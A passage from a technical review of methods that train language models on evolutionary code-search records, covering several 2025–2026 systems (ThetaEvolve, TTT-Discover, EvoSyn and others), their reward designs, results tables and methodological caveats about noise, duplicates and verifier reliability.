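where v is the result of the goal's own check, m is the average score on its sub-goals, and α sets the balance between them. Take α = 0.5 and a problem with two sub-goals. An attempt that fails overall but achieves one sub-goal scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, where an ordinary verifier would return 0. If a second attempt achieves only the other sub-goal, the pair scores 0.5, and the search becomes more likely to combine them.

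For training, Xu and colleagues put the attempts found this way in place of GRPO's ordinary samples. One test used MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several look-ups in Wikipedia. With ordinary sampling, every answer was wrong in 93% of GRPO's groups, so these groups provided no training signal, and training made the models worse. The table shows the percentage of questions that two Llama models answered correctly:

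| Training | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.01 | 6.58 |
| GRPO | 2.11 | 5.59 |
| GRPO with Monte Carlo tree search | 4.30 | 6.90 |
| GRPO with bidirectional evolutionary search | 9.08 | 10.74 |

Monte Carlo tree search extends promising attempts but never combines them. It took 382 seconds per training step with the smaller model, compared with 309 for the bidirectional method and 64 for ordinary GRPO, so computing time alone doesn't explain the difference. On Bamboogle, a separate set of questions, the larger model improved from 22.4% to 35.5%. The smaller model's gain, from 24.0% to 30.4%, could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about four points.

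Xu and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Ordinary training barely improved it, while the bidirectional method produced steady gains. The gains disappeared without the backward search, which suggests that recombination is only useful when there is a way to identify partial progress.

In theory, combining steps from different attempts might produce attempts that a model would rarely sample on its own. Under certain assumptions, almost everything a model samples has a probability close to a typical value for its length, while spliced attempts have some chance of falling outside this range. This argument doesn't show that such attempts are likely to be correct. Spliced attempts may also read oddly, since a step taken from one attempt can refer to something established only in the other.

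### An open model trained on search records

In August 2026, Chinese media reported the release of Frontis-MA1, a 35-billion-parameter open model for automated AI research. The paper *Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 26,259 examples used to fine-tune it, of which 9,014 are individual steps from evolutionary searches run with another company's model, GLM-4.7. The rest are complete solutions that models wrote in one attempt. The tasks are machine-learning problems, many of them from the contest site Kaggle.

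Yang and colleagues divided each search into short segments. A segment starts when the model writes a new program, improves one or combines two, and it continues through any repairs that follow. An improvement had to end with a better score than its parent, and a combination had to beat both of its parents. The final program also had to be good enough for a Kaggle medal. For segments of several steps, another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then compared each step with the final program and kept only steps whose idea or repair was still present in it. It rejected cosmetic changes, blind retries and edits that avoided a time limit only by training on less data. It also rejected edits that only tuned numbers, which were the most common kind in EvoTrace.

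The steps that remained consist of:

- 4,340 repairs
- 2,191 new programs
- 1,741 improvements
- 742 combinations

Fewer than one in ten fine-tuning examples show how to improve or combine working programs. Examples of repairs are easier to collect because a program that crashes has more room to improve than one that already works well.

The model then underwent reinforcement learning on the same four operations. The finished model won medals in 60.6% of attempts at 22 Kaggle tasks. With the same search system, the model it started from won medals in 39.4% of attempts, and GLM-4.7, the main teacher, did so in 51.5%. These comparisons reflect all of the training together, so they cannot show how much the 9,014 search steps contributed.

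*Evo²* (2026) applies a similar sequence to the software around a model, such as its prompts and tools. The method turns edits to that software and their results into fine-tuning examples, then applies reinforcement learning. It also recovers usable parts of incomplete or partly invalid attempts, which a simple filter would discard.

### Copies, luck and invented reasons

Programs from one lineage share most of their code. If 40 descendants of one packing program differ only in a few constants, fine-tuning on all of them gives that program 40 times the weight of a solution that appears once. The model may then memorise the program and reproduce it where it doesn't belong. Removing exact copies is not enough, because programs that differ by a single digit would all remain. SOAR filtered near-duplicates by using a second model to convert programs into lists of numbers, then comparing the lists.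 For their complete solutions, Yang and colleagues discarded programs with the same score on the same task and kept no more than four per task. Edits can also contradict each other. If a search changes a constant and later changes it back, both edits may enter the data as improvements.

That can happen because scores often depend partly on chance. If an edit has no real effect and the scores vary randomly, the child beats its parent half the time. Choosing only edits that set a new record doesn't solve the problem. If all the scores in a run were independent random draws, the second program would have a 1/2 chance of setting a record, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. A run of 52 programs would contain

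1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/52 ≈ 3.5

new records on average. Yang and colleagues report 229 new records in 66 runs of an older search system, which averaged 52 programs each. That is also 3.5 per run. The comparison is rough, because some programs fail and receive no score, and it ignores the size of the gains, which may be well beyond chance. Still, a new record on its own is weak evidence that the edit behind it was a good one.

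A program can also score well by luck because it happens to suit the visible tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from programming-contest problems on hidden tests. For two of the four search frameworks, apparent gains on the visible tests did not carry over to the hidden tests on at least 30% of the problems. In one case the visible score rose while the hidden rating fell by 1,610 points. Rerunning parent and child with new random seeds, and on tests that the search never used, would remove many of these false improvements but would require more computing.

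A different problem arises when the record contains an edit but no reasoning. A developer can ask a model to explain the edit afterwards, and the explanation may describe the code correctly, but it isn't the reasoning that produced the edit. The model is given the finished edit, and perhaps told that it worked, so its explanation will probably leave out the doubts and rejected alternatives. DeepSeek-AI suspected the same gap in solutions written by people. A model trained on such explanations learns to sound certain about an edit before its result could be known.

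Recorded reasoning is safer but can still be wrong, because the verifier scores only the program and a faulty argument can lead to a good edit. A developer could test whether the reasoning matters by comparing the probability the model assigns to the edit with and without it. SOAR avoids the issue because its examples contain only code, while Frontis-MA1's training kept the reasoning.

### How many examples a long run might yield

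Suppose a run tries 33,000 programs on one problem, 5% of them improve on their parents, and only one in ten of these improvements is distinct, with the rest being near-copies. The run then yields 1,650 improving edits, or 165 after near-copies are removed. A typical EvoTrace run wrote 535,000 tokens for about 100 programs. At that rate, this search would write about 177 million tokens.

| Share of programs that improve on their parents | Improving edits | Distinct improving edits | Tokens written per distinct edit |
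|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 330 | 33 | 5.4 million |
| 5% | 1,650 | 165 | 1.1 million |
| 10% | 3,300 | 330 | 0.5 million |

In the searches with Frontis-MA1, 4.7% of attempted improvements set a new record with the older search system and 9.4% with a newer one. Improving on the parent program is easier than beating every earlier program in the run, so the share of useful edits should be higher than this at first. But those runs averaged about 50 programs, and improvements probably become much rarer over thousands. No similar measurement supports the assumption that one in ten is distinct.

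At 165 distinct edits per run, it would take about 3,600 runs to match the 600,000 reasoning examples that DeepSeek used for R1. All the edits from one run concern the same problem, so adding problems would probably improve the data more than extending the runs. SOAR kept at most 100 examples from its 6,000 attempts at each puzzle, but it had 400 puzzles.

### What Google has made public

In their May 2026 report on AlphaEvolve's first year, Novikov and colleagues mention synthetic data generation only once, in a list of fields that also includes cryptography and neuroscience. This most likely means that AlphaEvolve found better algorithms for generating data, as it found better algorithms in the other fields, not that its search traces served as the data. They give more detail on other ways AlphaEvolve helps build AI systems, including a circuit design that Google put into its next generation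 of AI chips.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, describes AlphaEvolve as making its discoveries entirely while the model is in use, without training it on the target problem. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) combines this kind of search with learning during the run. The description of AlphaEvolve covers only the search itself and does not rule out that Google later trained Gemini on the results. Neither the white paper nor the first-year report says that it did.

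## Training the model while the search runs

The training examples described so far come from finished searches, but a developer can also train the model during a search. The developer scores a batch of edits, updates the weights and has the updated model write the next batch. Each batch builds on the programs found so far, so the training data reflect the search's latest progress. However, the model may start repeating a few successful ideas and lose the variety that the search depends on.

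### Taking turns between search and training

*Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoTune, which alternates between running a FunSearch-style search and updating the model with DPO. Each prompt contains two earlier programs with their scores, and the model writes several replies. To make preference pairs for DPO, EvoTune splits the programs that run into a better and a worse half and randomly pairs programs from one half with programs from the other. It also pairs programs that run with programs that fail, and it drops any pair whose better program scores below a moving threshold.

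EvoTune changes the DPO loss to keep the programs varied. Let u be a program's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the original model. The standard loss rewards a high log u for the better program, and log u can grow without limit. EvoTune uses −1/u instead. Doubling the better program's probability from its original value raises this term from −1 to −0.5, and further increases can add less than another 0.5, so concentrating probability on a few winners does little to improve the loss. Each update also restarts from the original model and uses good programs from every stage of the search.

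Surina and colleagues tested three models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters on three problems: packing items into bins as they arrive, planning short round trips through a set of cities, and fitting blocks onto a grid. They ran every setting ten times. After 22,400 programs, EvoTune's 50 best programs came closer to the optimum than those from search alone for all nine combinations of model and problem, including on new instances of each problem. The size of the gains varied. For bin packing, the shortfall from the optimum shrank by 15% with a Llama model and by 5% with a Granite model. For the round trips, it shrank by at most 2%. The databases also contained more distinct scores with training than without, so there was no sign of lost variety.

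Both methods generate the same number of programs in the comparison, but EvoTune uses more computation because it also trains the model. Surina and colleagues had to tune the training carefully before the best programs improved, although the average program improved in almost every run. The experiments include bin packing with new items, but they do not test whether a model trained on one problem gets better at another.

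### How ThetaEvolve rewards an edit

ThetaEvolve uses GRPO inside an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's loop. At each step it draws 32 parent programs from a database of up to 10,000 and has one small model write 16 children for each, which makes 512 new programs. GRPO then compares each child with its 15 siblings. Replies that produce no valid solution receive a negative reward:

| Fault in the reply | Reward |
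|---|---|
| contains no edit in the required format | −0.4 |
| leaves the program unchanged | −0.3 |
| produces a program that crashes, runs out of time or returns nothing | −0.2 |
| produces an invalid solution, such as overlapping circles | −0.1 |

The penalty for unchanged programs matters most when the parent's score is near a record. Almost every real change then lowers the score, so an unchanged copy of the parent would outscore most of its siblings. To block this shortcut completely, ThetaEvolve also penalises a child that repeats any other program in the database.

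A valid program earns its score, which works well for circle packing. On other problems, all good scores lie close together. In the second autocorrelation inequality, for example, a program constructs a function, and the score measures how flat the function's convolution with itself is. (The convolution measures how much a function overlaps with a reversed copy of itself as the copy slides past.) Typical scores run from 0.90 to 0.96. For such problems *ThetaEvolve* gives a formula that stretches the range:

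R = k · [clip((s − L) / (U − L), 0, 1)]^α

Here s is the score, and L and U are bounds the user sets. The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The factor k is 3, and a larger α favours scores close to the upper bound. When lower scores are better, U − s replaces s − L.

Take a group of four in which one program crashes and the others score 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. With illustrative settings of L = 0.90, U = 0.96 and α = 1, the GRPO advantages change as follows:

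| Program | Advantage from raw scores | Advantage after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| crashes | −1.73 | −1.39 |
| scores 0.92 | +0.54 | −0.38 |
| scores 0.94 | +0.58 | +0.46 |
| scores 0.96 | +0.62 | +1.31 |

A model trained on raw scores learns to avoid crashes but learns almost nothing about which working program is better. Reward shaping corrects this but adds settings to tune. On one problem, α = 3 suited a model with 8 billion parameters but was too steep for one with 1.5 billion, which rarely scored near the top of the range.

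### ThetaEvolve's results with and without training

The table compares training to search alone, over three runs each. Search alone ran for three times as many steps with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about one and a half times as many with the 8-billion-parameter model. The goal in the third autocorrelation inequality is to find a function whose convolution with itself has a low peak, and the goal in the determinant problem is to find a 29 × 29 matrix of +1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant.

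| Problem | Model | Trained, mean | Trained, best | Search alone, mean | Search alone, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 1.5 billion | 2.3498 | 2.5225 | 2.0991 | 2.2491 |
| Circle packing | 8 billion | 2.635984 | 2.635986 | 2.635954 | 2.635983 |
| Third autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.5 billion | 1.6412 | 1.6053 | 1.6766 | 1.6123 |
| Third autocorrelation | 8 billion | 1.5210 | 1.4930 | 1.5491 | 1.5084 |
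| Determinant (higher is better) | 1.5 billion | 0.4808 | 0.5635 | 0.4920 | 0.5375 |
| Determinant | 8 billion | 0.5696 | 0.5764 | 0.5515 | 0.5733 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | 8 billion | 0.9444 | 0.9469 | 0.9418 | 0.9434 |

Training improved the best result in all seven comparisons and the mean in six. The exception is the small model on the determinant problem, where the longer search without training had the higher mean.

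The larger model's best packings beat AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 with or without training, even after a correction for the slight overlaps the verifier allows, so the record can't be attributed to training. The small model gained far more from training, but it started much lower, and its best packing, 2.5225, is still worse than the simple grid layout's 2.541.

### Three tests of what the model learned

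A model that improves during a run may have learned to search better, or only to write edits in the right format. *ThetaEvolve* reports three experiments relevant to this question, all with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The first experiment froze the weights from step 150 of the best circle-packing run and used them for ordinary search. On circle packing, the frozen model improved its programs faster than the original model. It also did better on average on two problems it had not trained on, often matching models trained on those problems, though its best scores there improved only slightly.

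In the second experiment, every training attempt started from the initial program instead of a parent drawn from the database. This did worse than ThetaEvolve's search without training. A model this small almost never writes an advanced program in one attempt, so it learns little from such attempts.

The third experiment replaced the score with a fixed reward of 1 for any edit in the correct format that changed the program. Learning the format was not enough to improve on search alone for the third autocorrelation inequality. The average result was 1.678, about the same as with search alone, and the best was 1.674, much worse than search alone's best of 1.612.

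However, the format reward did not distinguish programs that ran from programs that crashed. A model trained on circle packing may have learned to write numerical Python that finishes in time and returns a valid answer, which would also help on the other problems. That skill is useful, but more ordinary than knowing which idea to try next. Nobody tested the format-trained model on new problems, which would have shown how much of the transfer came from format alone.

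The transfer result also rests on little data. Three runs per setting are weak statistical evidence, because even if training had no effect, all three trained runs would beat all three untrained ones in 1 case out of 20. The transfer test also used a single trained model, taken from the best of its runs, so repeating the search with it does not show whether another round of training would have produced a model that transfers equally well. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a similar limitation in *AGAR*, which tested an evolutionary system on 19 tasks with three seeds each. They declined to say which components produced the gains because the differences between configurations were within the noise.

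*ThetaEvolve* presents the result as a sign that the method might extend to general post-training. It suggests training on several problems at once, which is a reasonable next experiment. The evidence does not yet establish a general training method, because only one model was trained, the transfer was from one numerical construction problem to two others, and the starting level was below that of a simple grid.

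### An objective for one excellent solution

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a system that trains a model on one problem to find a single excellent solution to it. The model does not have to be good at anything else, or even solve that problem reliably.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which suits a model that many people will use. TTT-Discover instead maximises

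J = log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward of an attempt and β sets how strongly high rewards dominate. Suppose that one model scores 2 every time, while another scores 1 nine times out of ten and 4 once. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.3. With β = 2, however, J is 4 for the first model and 5.7 for the second, so training would favour the one with the occasional high score.

The advantage of an attempt under this entropic objective is e^(βR), divided by the average of that quantity over the group, minus 1. A further term penalises drift from the original model. For four attempts that score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the advantages without that term are:

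| Score | GRPO | Entropic objective with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.41 | −0.94 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.41 | +2.10 |

GRPO leaves the probability of average attempts unchanged, while the entropic objective lowers it along with the probability of the worst attempt. A large β makes training unstable early on, and a small β makes the advantages vanish later, when improvements become tiny. TTT-Discover therefore recalculates β for each starting program so that the weights differ from equal weights by the same amount.

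It also has its own way of choosing where to start, adapted from programs that play board games. Each stored solution s receives the value

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward of any solution that the model has produced from s, or the reward of s itself if the model has not yet started from it. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher, T counts all the starts so far, and n(s) counts those from s or its descendants. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. Because Q uses the best result rather than the average, a mediocre solution that once led to an outstanding one keeps a high value. The second term falls as n(s) grows, so the search also tries solutions it has rarely built on.

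At each of 50 steps, TTT-Discover picks eight starting solutions and has the model make 64 attempts from each, for a total of 25,600 attempts per run. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a run costs about $500 per problem, even though the method trains only a small set of added weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* reports costs of $15 to $30 per case on a different mathematical problem, using a search that updated no weights.

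### What TTT-Discover's training added

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts. Both comparison methods used the same model and number of attempts as TTT-Discover. One test was Erdős' minimum overlap problem, which is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one set and a member of the other occurs too often. Another was a graphics-processor program, or kernel, from a public competition for the fastest code.

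| Method | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | Kernel time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 | 1,371 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 | not tested |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 | not tested |
| Best of 25,600 | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 | 5,390 |
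| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 | 1,161 |

TTT-Discover set records on the minimum overlap problem, the first autocorrelation inequality and the kernel. It also beat the top human scores in two past programming contests. In one of them, it started from a program that would have placed fifth and beat the top score by 0.01%. It did worse than AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation inequality, matched the existing record for circle packing and did not beat the best human entry in a second kernel competition.

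The comparison with OpenEvolve is not quite fair, because its prompts grew so long that the context limit cut off many of its replies. On the minimum overlap problem, independent attempts beat both OpenEvolve and AlphaEvolve, so part of the advantage over AlphaEvolve came from the newer model or the number of attempts.

An ablation on the kernel task separates training from the reuse of earlier solutions. The table gives the running time of the best kernel in microseconds:

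| Training | Builds on earlier solutions | Always starts from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| Entropic objective | 1,203 | 5,274 |

Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference, and without it training achieved almost nothing. This agrees with ThetaEvolve's failed experiment with restarts. With reuse, the entropic objective cut the time by a further 42%, whereas training on the average reward barely helped. These are single runs on one task, and more tuning might have helped the weaker variants. The results suggest that the gain came from optimizing for exceptional results, which is an odd way to train a model that has to perform well in general use.

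The method also needs a score that rises gradually. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave problems with rare or all-or-nothing rewards, such as most questions with a single right answer, to future work.

### When each evaluation is expensive

A batch of 512 programs is practical when each takes seconds to score, but not when each is a recommendation system that the verifier has to train for up to 20 minutes. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts training to such slow scoring in two ways.

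The first is a division of labour. A small model with 4 or 8 billion parameters proposes ideas, judges whether they are new and picks one, and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the code. Training changes only the small model. If the small model also wrote the code, a good idea would often get a low score because of a programming error, and training would discourage the idea.

The second change is for the late stage of a search, when candidates' scores differ very little. Scores of 2.6301, 2.6302, 2.6302 and 2.6303 produce the same GRPO advantages as 1, 2, 2 and 3, even if the differences are only noise. With small batches, this can make training unstable. PACEvolve++ begins with advantages based on the group average and gradually shifts to advantages based on how much each candidate raises the best score in a random subset of the group. For subsets of two and the scores 1, 2, 2 and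 3, the new advantages are −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67 after rescaling, so the best candidate gets more of the credit. The rescaling would still amplify noise, but the system skips an update if the spread of the scores is too small.

Yan and colleagues compared this objective with those of ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover in their own search system on three engineering tasks. PACEvolve++ improved fastest on all three. On one, search without training eventually reached the same near-optimal result but needed twice as many evaluations. The comparison tests the objectives with smaller batches than their designers used and does not rank the complete systems. Like TTT-Discover, PACEvolve++ adapts to one task at a time. Any general skill its small model learned would be in choosing ideas, since another model writes the programs.

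### Notes instead of weight updates

A search can also learn from experience by keeping notes instead of training the model. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the weight updates in TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve with a written memory. After every second step, the model reads the latest results and records guidelines, which cover practical matters such as an argument that a certain function does not accept, and strategies, which describe the ideas behind successful edits. Every prompt includes the guidelines, and half of the attempts also receive an instruction that adapts a strategy to the parent program.

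Memory gave better scores than training in all nine comparisons, which covered five mathematical problems and three models. With Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, it needed 83–85% fewer arithmetic operations and about half the running time, not counting the evaluation of programs. Using both methods together did not help:

| Method, with Qwen3-8B | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | Minimum overlap (lower is better) |
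|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.944771 | 0.380957 |
| Training | 0.9472 | 0.380932 |
| Memory | 0.949248 | 0.380927 |
| Both | 0.944141 | 0.380944 |

Liu and colleagues took the scores for training alone from the original papers and ran only the other settings, so the setups may not match exactly. For instance, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a ten-minute limit on running each mathematical program, while Liu and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds and list that limit for the original code too. The memory system also made model calls beyond the 25,600 attempts, although the cost figures include them.

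Their runs with neither method suggest that some of the reported gains from training are no larger than the variation between runs or setups. On the second autocorrelation inequality with ThetaEvolve's 8-billion-parameter model, a single run with frozen weights reached 0.9474, better than the 0.9469 published for the best of three trained runs. On the first autocorrelation inequality with Qwen3-8B, frozen weights and training tied at about 1.5052.

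Notes can also carry over to other problems. In *EvoMem*, Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues (2026) extracted ideas from finished searches and gave the model up to three of them for each new edit, excluding notes from the benchmark being tested. This improved average results or speed in most settings, but the effect varied by task. Search experience can therefore transfer without any change to the model's weights.

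A model can also keep notes without learning from them. AGAR at first had a model rewrite its guidelines after each period of search. In 206 runs, Li and colleagues found that successive versions shared little text and that nothing removed a rewrite that made things worse. They switched to small edits to a numbered list of rules, with a later check on whether each edit had helped.

For anyone who wants to solve a single problem, notes are a strong and cheaper alternative to training. They don't achieve what AlphaEvolve's developers proposed, because the next model would still need the notes to reproduce the gains. Experiments would have to show that training changes the weights in a way that helps the model without notes, and on more than one problem.

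### Training on many problems at once

The broadest test of transfer so far trains models on records of finished searches instead of using reinforcement learning during the search. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, ran OpenEvolve with a 397-billion-parameter model on 371 tasks and collected about 156,000 search steps. The tasks include mathematical constructions, contest programming, kernels and fitting formulas to data. They then fine-tuned four smaller models on 30,445 edits that led to improvements, taken from 355 of the tasks, and used each model to make the edits in new searches of 100 iterations.

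Across 22 evaluation tasks, the fine-tuned models beat the originals by 10.22% on average. The results for each model are much less even. The table shows the average gain on ten tasks from mathematics, algorithm design and computer systems, and the average score out of 100 on six contest problems:

| Model | Average gain on ten tasks | Contest score before | Contest score after |
|---|---|---|---|
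| 2 billion parameters | 1.56% | 0.00 | 6.12 |
| 4 billion | 3.40% | 14.52 | 31.97 |
| 8 billion | 3.17% | 24.21 | 24.56 |
| 9 billion | 10.24% | 32.46 | 46.01 |

Some of these averages depend heavily on a single task. The 9-billion model improved by 65% on circle packing, from 1.17 to 1.94, still far below the simple layout's 2.541. Without that task, its average gain is about 4%. The 4-billion model improved by 74% on one systems task and got 62% worse on the determinant problem. Without the systems task, its average gain becomes a loss of about 4%.

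The contest problems provide better evidence. All four models improved on them, two by a wide margin, although the 8-billion model gained only 0.35 points. Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355 also raised performance on held-out problems by 14.1% on average. One would expect this pattern if the models were learning something general, and ThetaEvolve's single-problem experiment could not have shown it. But the models were imitating a far larger model, so part of what they learned may be its general programming skill and not how to search.

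The choice of training examples also mattered. When Lee and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on all the steps, including those that lowered the score, it did worse on the minimum overlap problem than before any fine-tuning. The failed edits helped only when contrasted with good ones in a further round of preference training, which raised the same model's contest score from 24.56 to 37.30.

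Lee and colleagues also used the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the starting point for reinforcement learning on one problem at a time, with an open-source reproduction of TTT-Discover. On the minimum overlap problem it finished at 0.380948, compared with 0.380956 for the ordinary model, and the two models tied on two circle-packing problems. The fine-tuned model should have had a head start if practice on hundreds of tasks had taught it how to search.

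## Generating new tasks together with their verifiers

Lee and colleagues could train on 355 tasks only because each task came with a program that scores solutions. Longer searches on fewer tasks would have been a poor substitute, since a model that learns from hundreds of edits to circle-packing programs may get much better at packing circles without improving at other tasks.

A program that learns Go by playing against itself doesn't need a supply of new problems, because it reaches a huge variety of positions from the same empty board. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, point out that mathematical proof has no such universal starting position. Each proof starts from a particular statement, so a system needs many different statements to learn many kinds of proof. Programming also requires many different problems,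 and each one usually needs its own tests. Writing tens of thousands of problems and verifiers by hand would be impractical for most developers, so they have models generate both.

### How EvoSyn decides which tests to trust

A model can write a programming problem, several solutions and several sets of tests, but any of them may be wrong. If a solution fails a test, either the solution or the test could be at fault. *Powering Verifiable Learning via Automated Evolutionary Data Synthesis* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSyn, which uses evolutionary code search to find a rule for choosing among the tests. The search evolves only this rule, and the problems, solutions and tests come from ordinary prompting.

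EvoSyn starts with a small set of seed problems that have human-written tests. It used 51 seeds for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Given only the problem description, a strong model writes 16 solutions and 16 test suites for each problem. EvoSyn then runs every solution against every suite, which gives 256 results per problem.

The rule is a short program that uses these results to rank the solutions and the suites. The initial version prefers solutions that pass more suites and suites that accept more solutions. This is a crude start, since a suite that accepts everything is useless. A language model then rewrites the rule in a loop modelled on AlphaEvolve's, with islands and MAP-Elites. To score each version, EvoSyn checks two criteria on every seed problem:

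- The top-ranked solution must pass the human-written tests.
- The top-ranked suite must agree with the human-written tests about both the best-ranked and the worst-ranked solution.

A rule's score is the share of seed problems on which it meets both criteria. The best rule scored 59% within 20 iterations, more than ten points above the initial rule.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOSYN*, an earlier version of the paper, give the code of the best rule for LiveCodeBench. The quality of a solution is the fraction of suites it passes. The quality of a suite is the average quality of the solutions it accepts minus the average quality of those it rejects. Suppose there are four solutions, A to D, and three suites:

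| Suite | Solutions it accepts | Number accepted | Score under the evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 3 | 0.22 |
| 2 | A, B | 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | D | 1 | −0.22 |

Solutions A and B each pass two of the three suites, while C and D each pass one. A rule that counts accepted solutions would choose suite 1. The evolved rule chooses suite 2 because that suite separates the stronger solutions from the weaker ones most clearly. This choice is wrong if C is correct and suite 2 contains a mistake. The rule relies on agreement, so it can't detect an error that most of the solutions share.

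With the rule fixed, the model writes new problems, using the seeds as examples. EvoSyn removes duplicates, generates 16 solutions and 16 suites for each problem, and keeps the top-ranked suite and the best solutions. It discards a problem if its suites all rank the same, which usually means the problem is trivial or the suites are unreliable. For LiveCodeBench, 231 problems remained, apparently out of 1,250. That would mean 320,000 runs of a solution against a suite, or nearly 1,400 for each problem kept.

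### What EvoSyn's data added

Du and colleagues used the 231 problems for RLVR. For AgentBench-OS, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks in an operating system, they generated 673 tasks. Reinforcement learning was too expensive there, so they trained smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's successful attempts. The table shows the percentage of benchmark problems solved. The "random suite" column uses the same training problems but chooses one of the 16 suites at random. CodeT is an older, hand-designed rule that looks for large groups of solutions passing the same tests.

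| Benchmark and model | Before training | Random suite | CodeT | EvoSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B | 17.0 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 22.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 21.1 | 22.4 | 24.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| AgentBench-OS, Qwen3-4B | 1.0 | 36.0 | 39.1 | 40.0 |
| AgentBench-OS, Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 32.8 | 43.3 | 44.9 |
| AgentBench-OS, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 22.0 | 27.2 | 37.6 |

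EvoSyn's choice of suite beat a random choice in all six cases, by 2 to 16 points. Its lead over CodeT was often small. On AgentBench-OS, it was about one task out of 129 for one Qwen model and about two for the other.

All three models outperformed their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which solved 30.1% of AgentBench-OS. This is possible because the tests let the developer keep only the teacher's successes. But the same 129 tasks were both the seeds and the benchmark, so the generator had the test tasks as input when it wrote the training tasks. The models also improved by at least 21 points with randomly chosen suites, so much of the gain must have come simply from practising this kind of task.

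Du and colleagues name as limitations the computation needed to run so many combinations and the difficulty of getting varied problems from few seeds. EvoSyn makes generated tests more reliable, but its 231 problems are modelled on 51 others and so add little variety.

### Puzzles, theorems and certified programs

Developers can avoid doubtful tests by generating tasks that a general-purpose checker can handle. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) has a model invent puzzles about short Python programs, which Python can check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (Hubert et al.) proves statements in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. *Formal Disco* (Poesia, Henniger et al., 2026) generates programs along with proofs that they meet their specifications.

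| | Absolute Zero | AlphaProof | Formal Disco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | one trivial program | about 1 million mathematics problems in ordinary language | 100,000 project descriptions from GitHub, plus language documentation |
| Filter | program runs, avoids unsafe packages and gives the same output twice | statement is valid Lean | compiler and verifier accept the program |
| Volume | up to 192 proposals per training step | about 80 million statements | over 100,000 programs |
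| Measured gain | average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 (7-billion-parameter coding model) | past Olympiad problems solved from 43.7% to 58.3%, by training on variants of each problem | verification hints restored in one attempt from 8.7% to 43.0% (VerusBench) |

In *Absolute Zero*, each task starts from a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program drops the first number in a list and doubles the rest, so that 3, 5, 8 becomes 10, 16. The model can practise three skills:

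- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that gives the required output. Here 0, 5, 8 would also be correct.
- Induction: write the program from a short description and some input-output pairs. Further pairs, which the model does not see, test the result.

One model both proposes and solves the tasks. As with SOAR's relabelled puzzles, the answers are correct by construction, but nothing guarantees that a puzzle is worth solving. The check for randomness is also weak, because a program that returns a coin flip gives the same output on two runs half the time.

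The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best comparison model trained on human-chosen problems by 1.8 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, self-proposed tasks added only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 added by human-chosen mathematics problems.

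Part of the improvement may be that the models learned to answer questions properly. The general 7-billion-parameter base model rose from 27.5 to 38.4 on the mathematics tests, but the developer's instruction-tuned version already scored 37.0. Even so, the base model reached 38.4 by training on Python puzzles, without a single mathematics problem.

### AlphaProof's supply of theorems

A language model produced AlphaProof's 80 million training problems by translating ordinary mathematics into Lean. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly. Mistranslated problems can still be used for training, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove them and Lean can check the result. The training set includes an average of about 80 translations of each original problem, so it is less varied than a set of 80 million separate problems would be.

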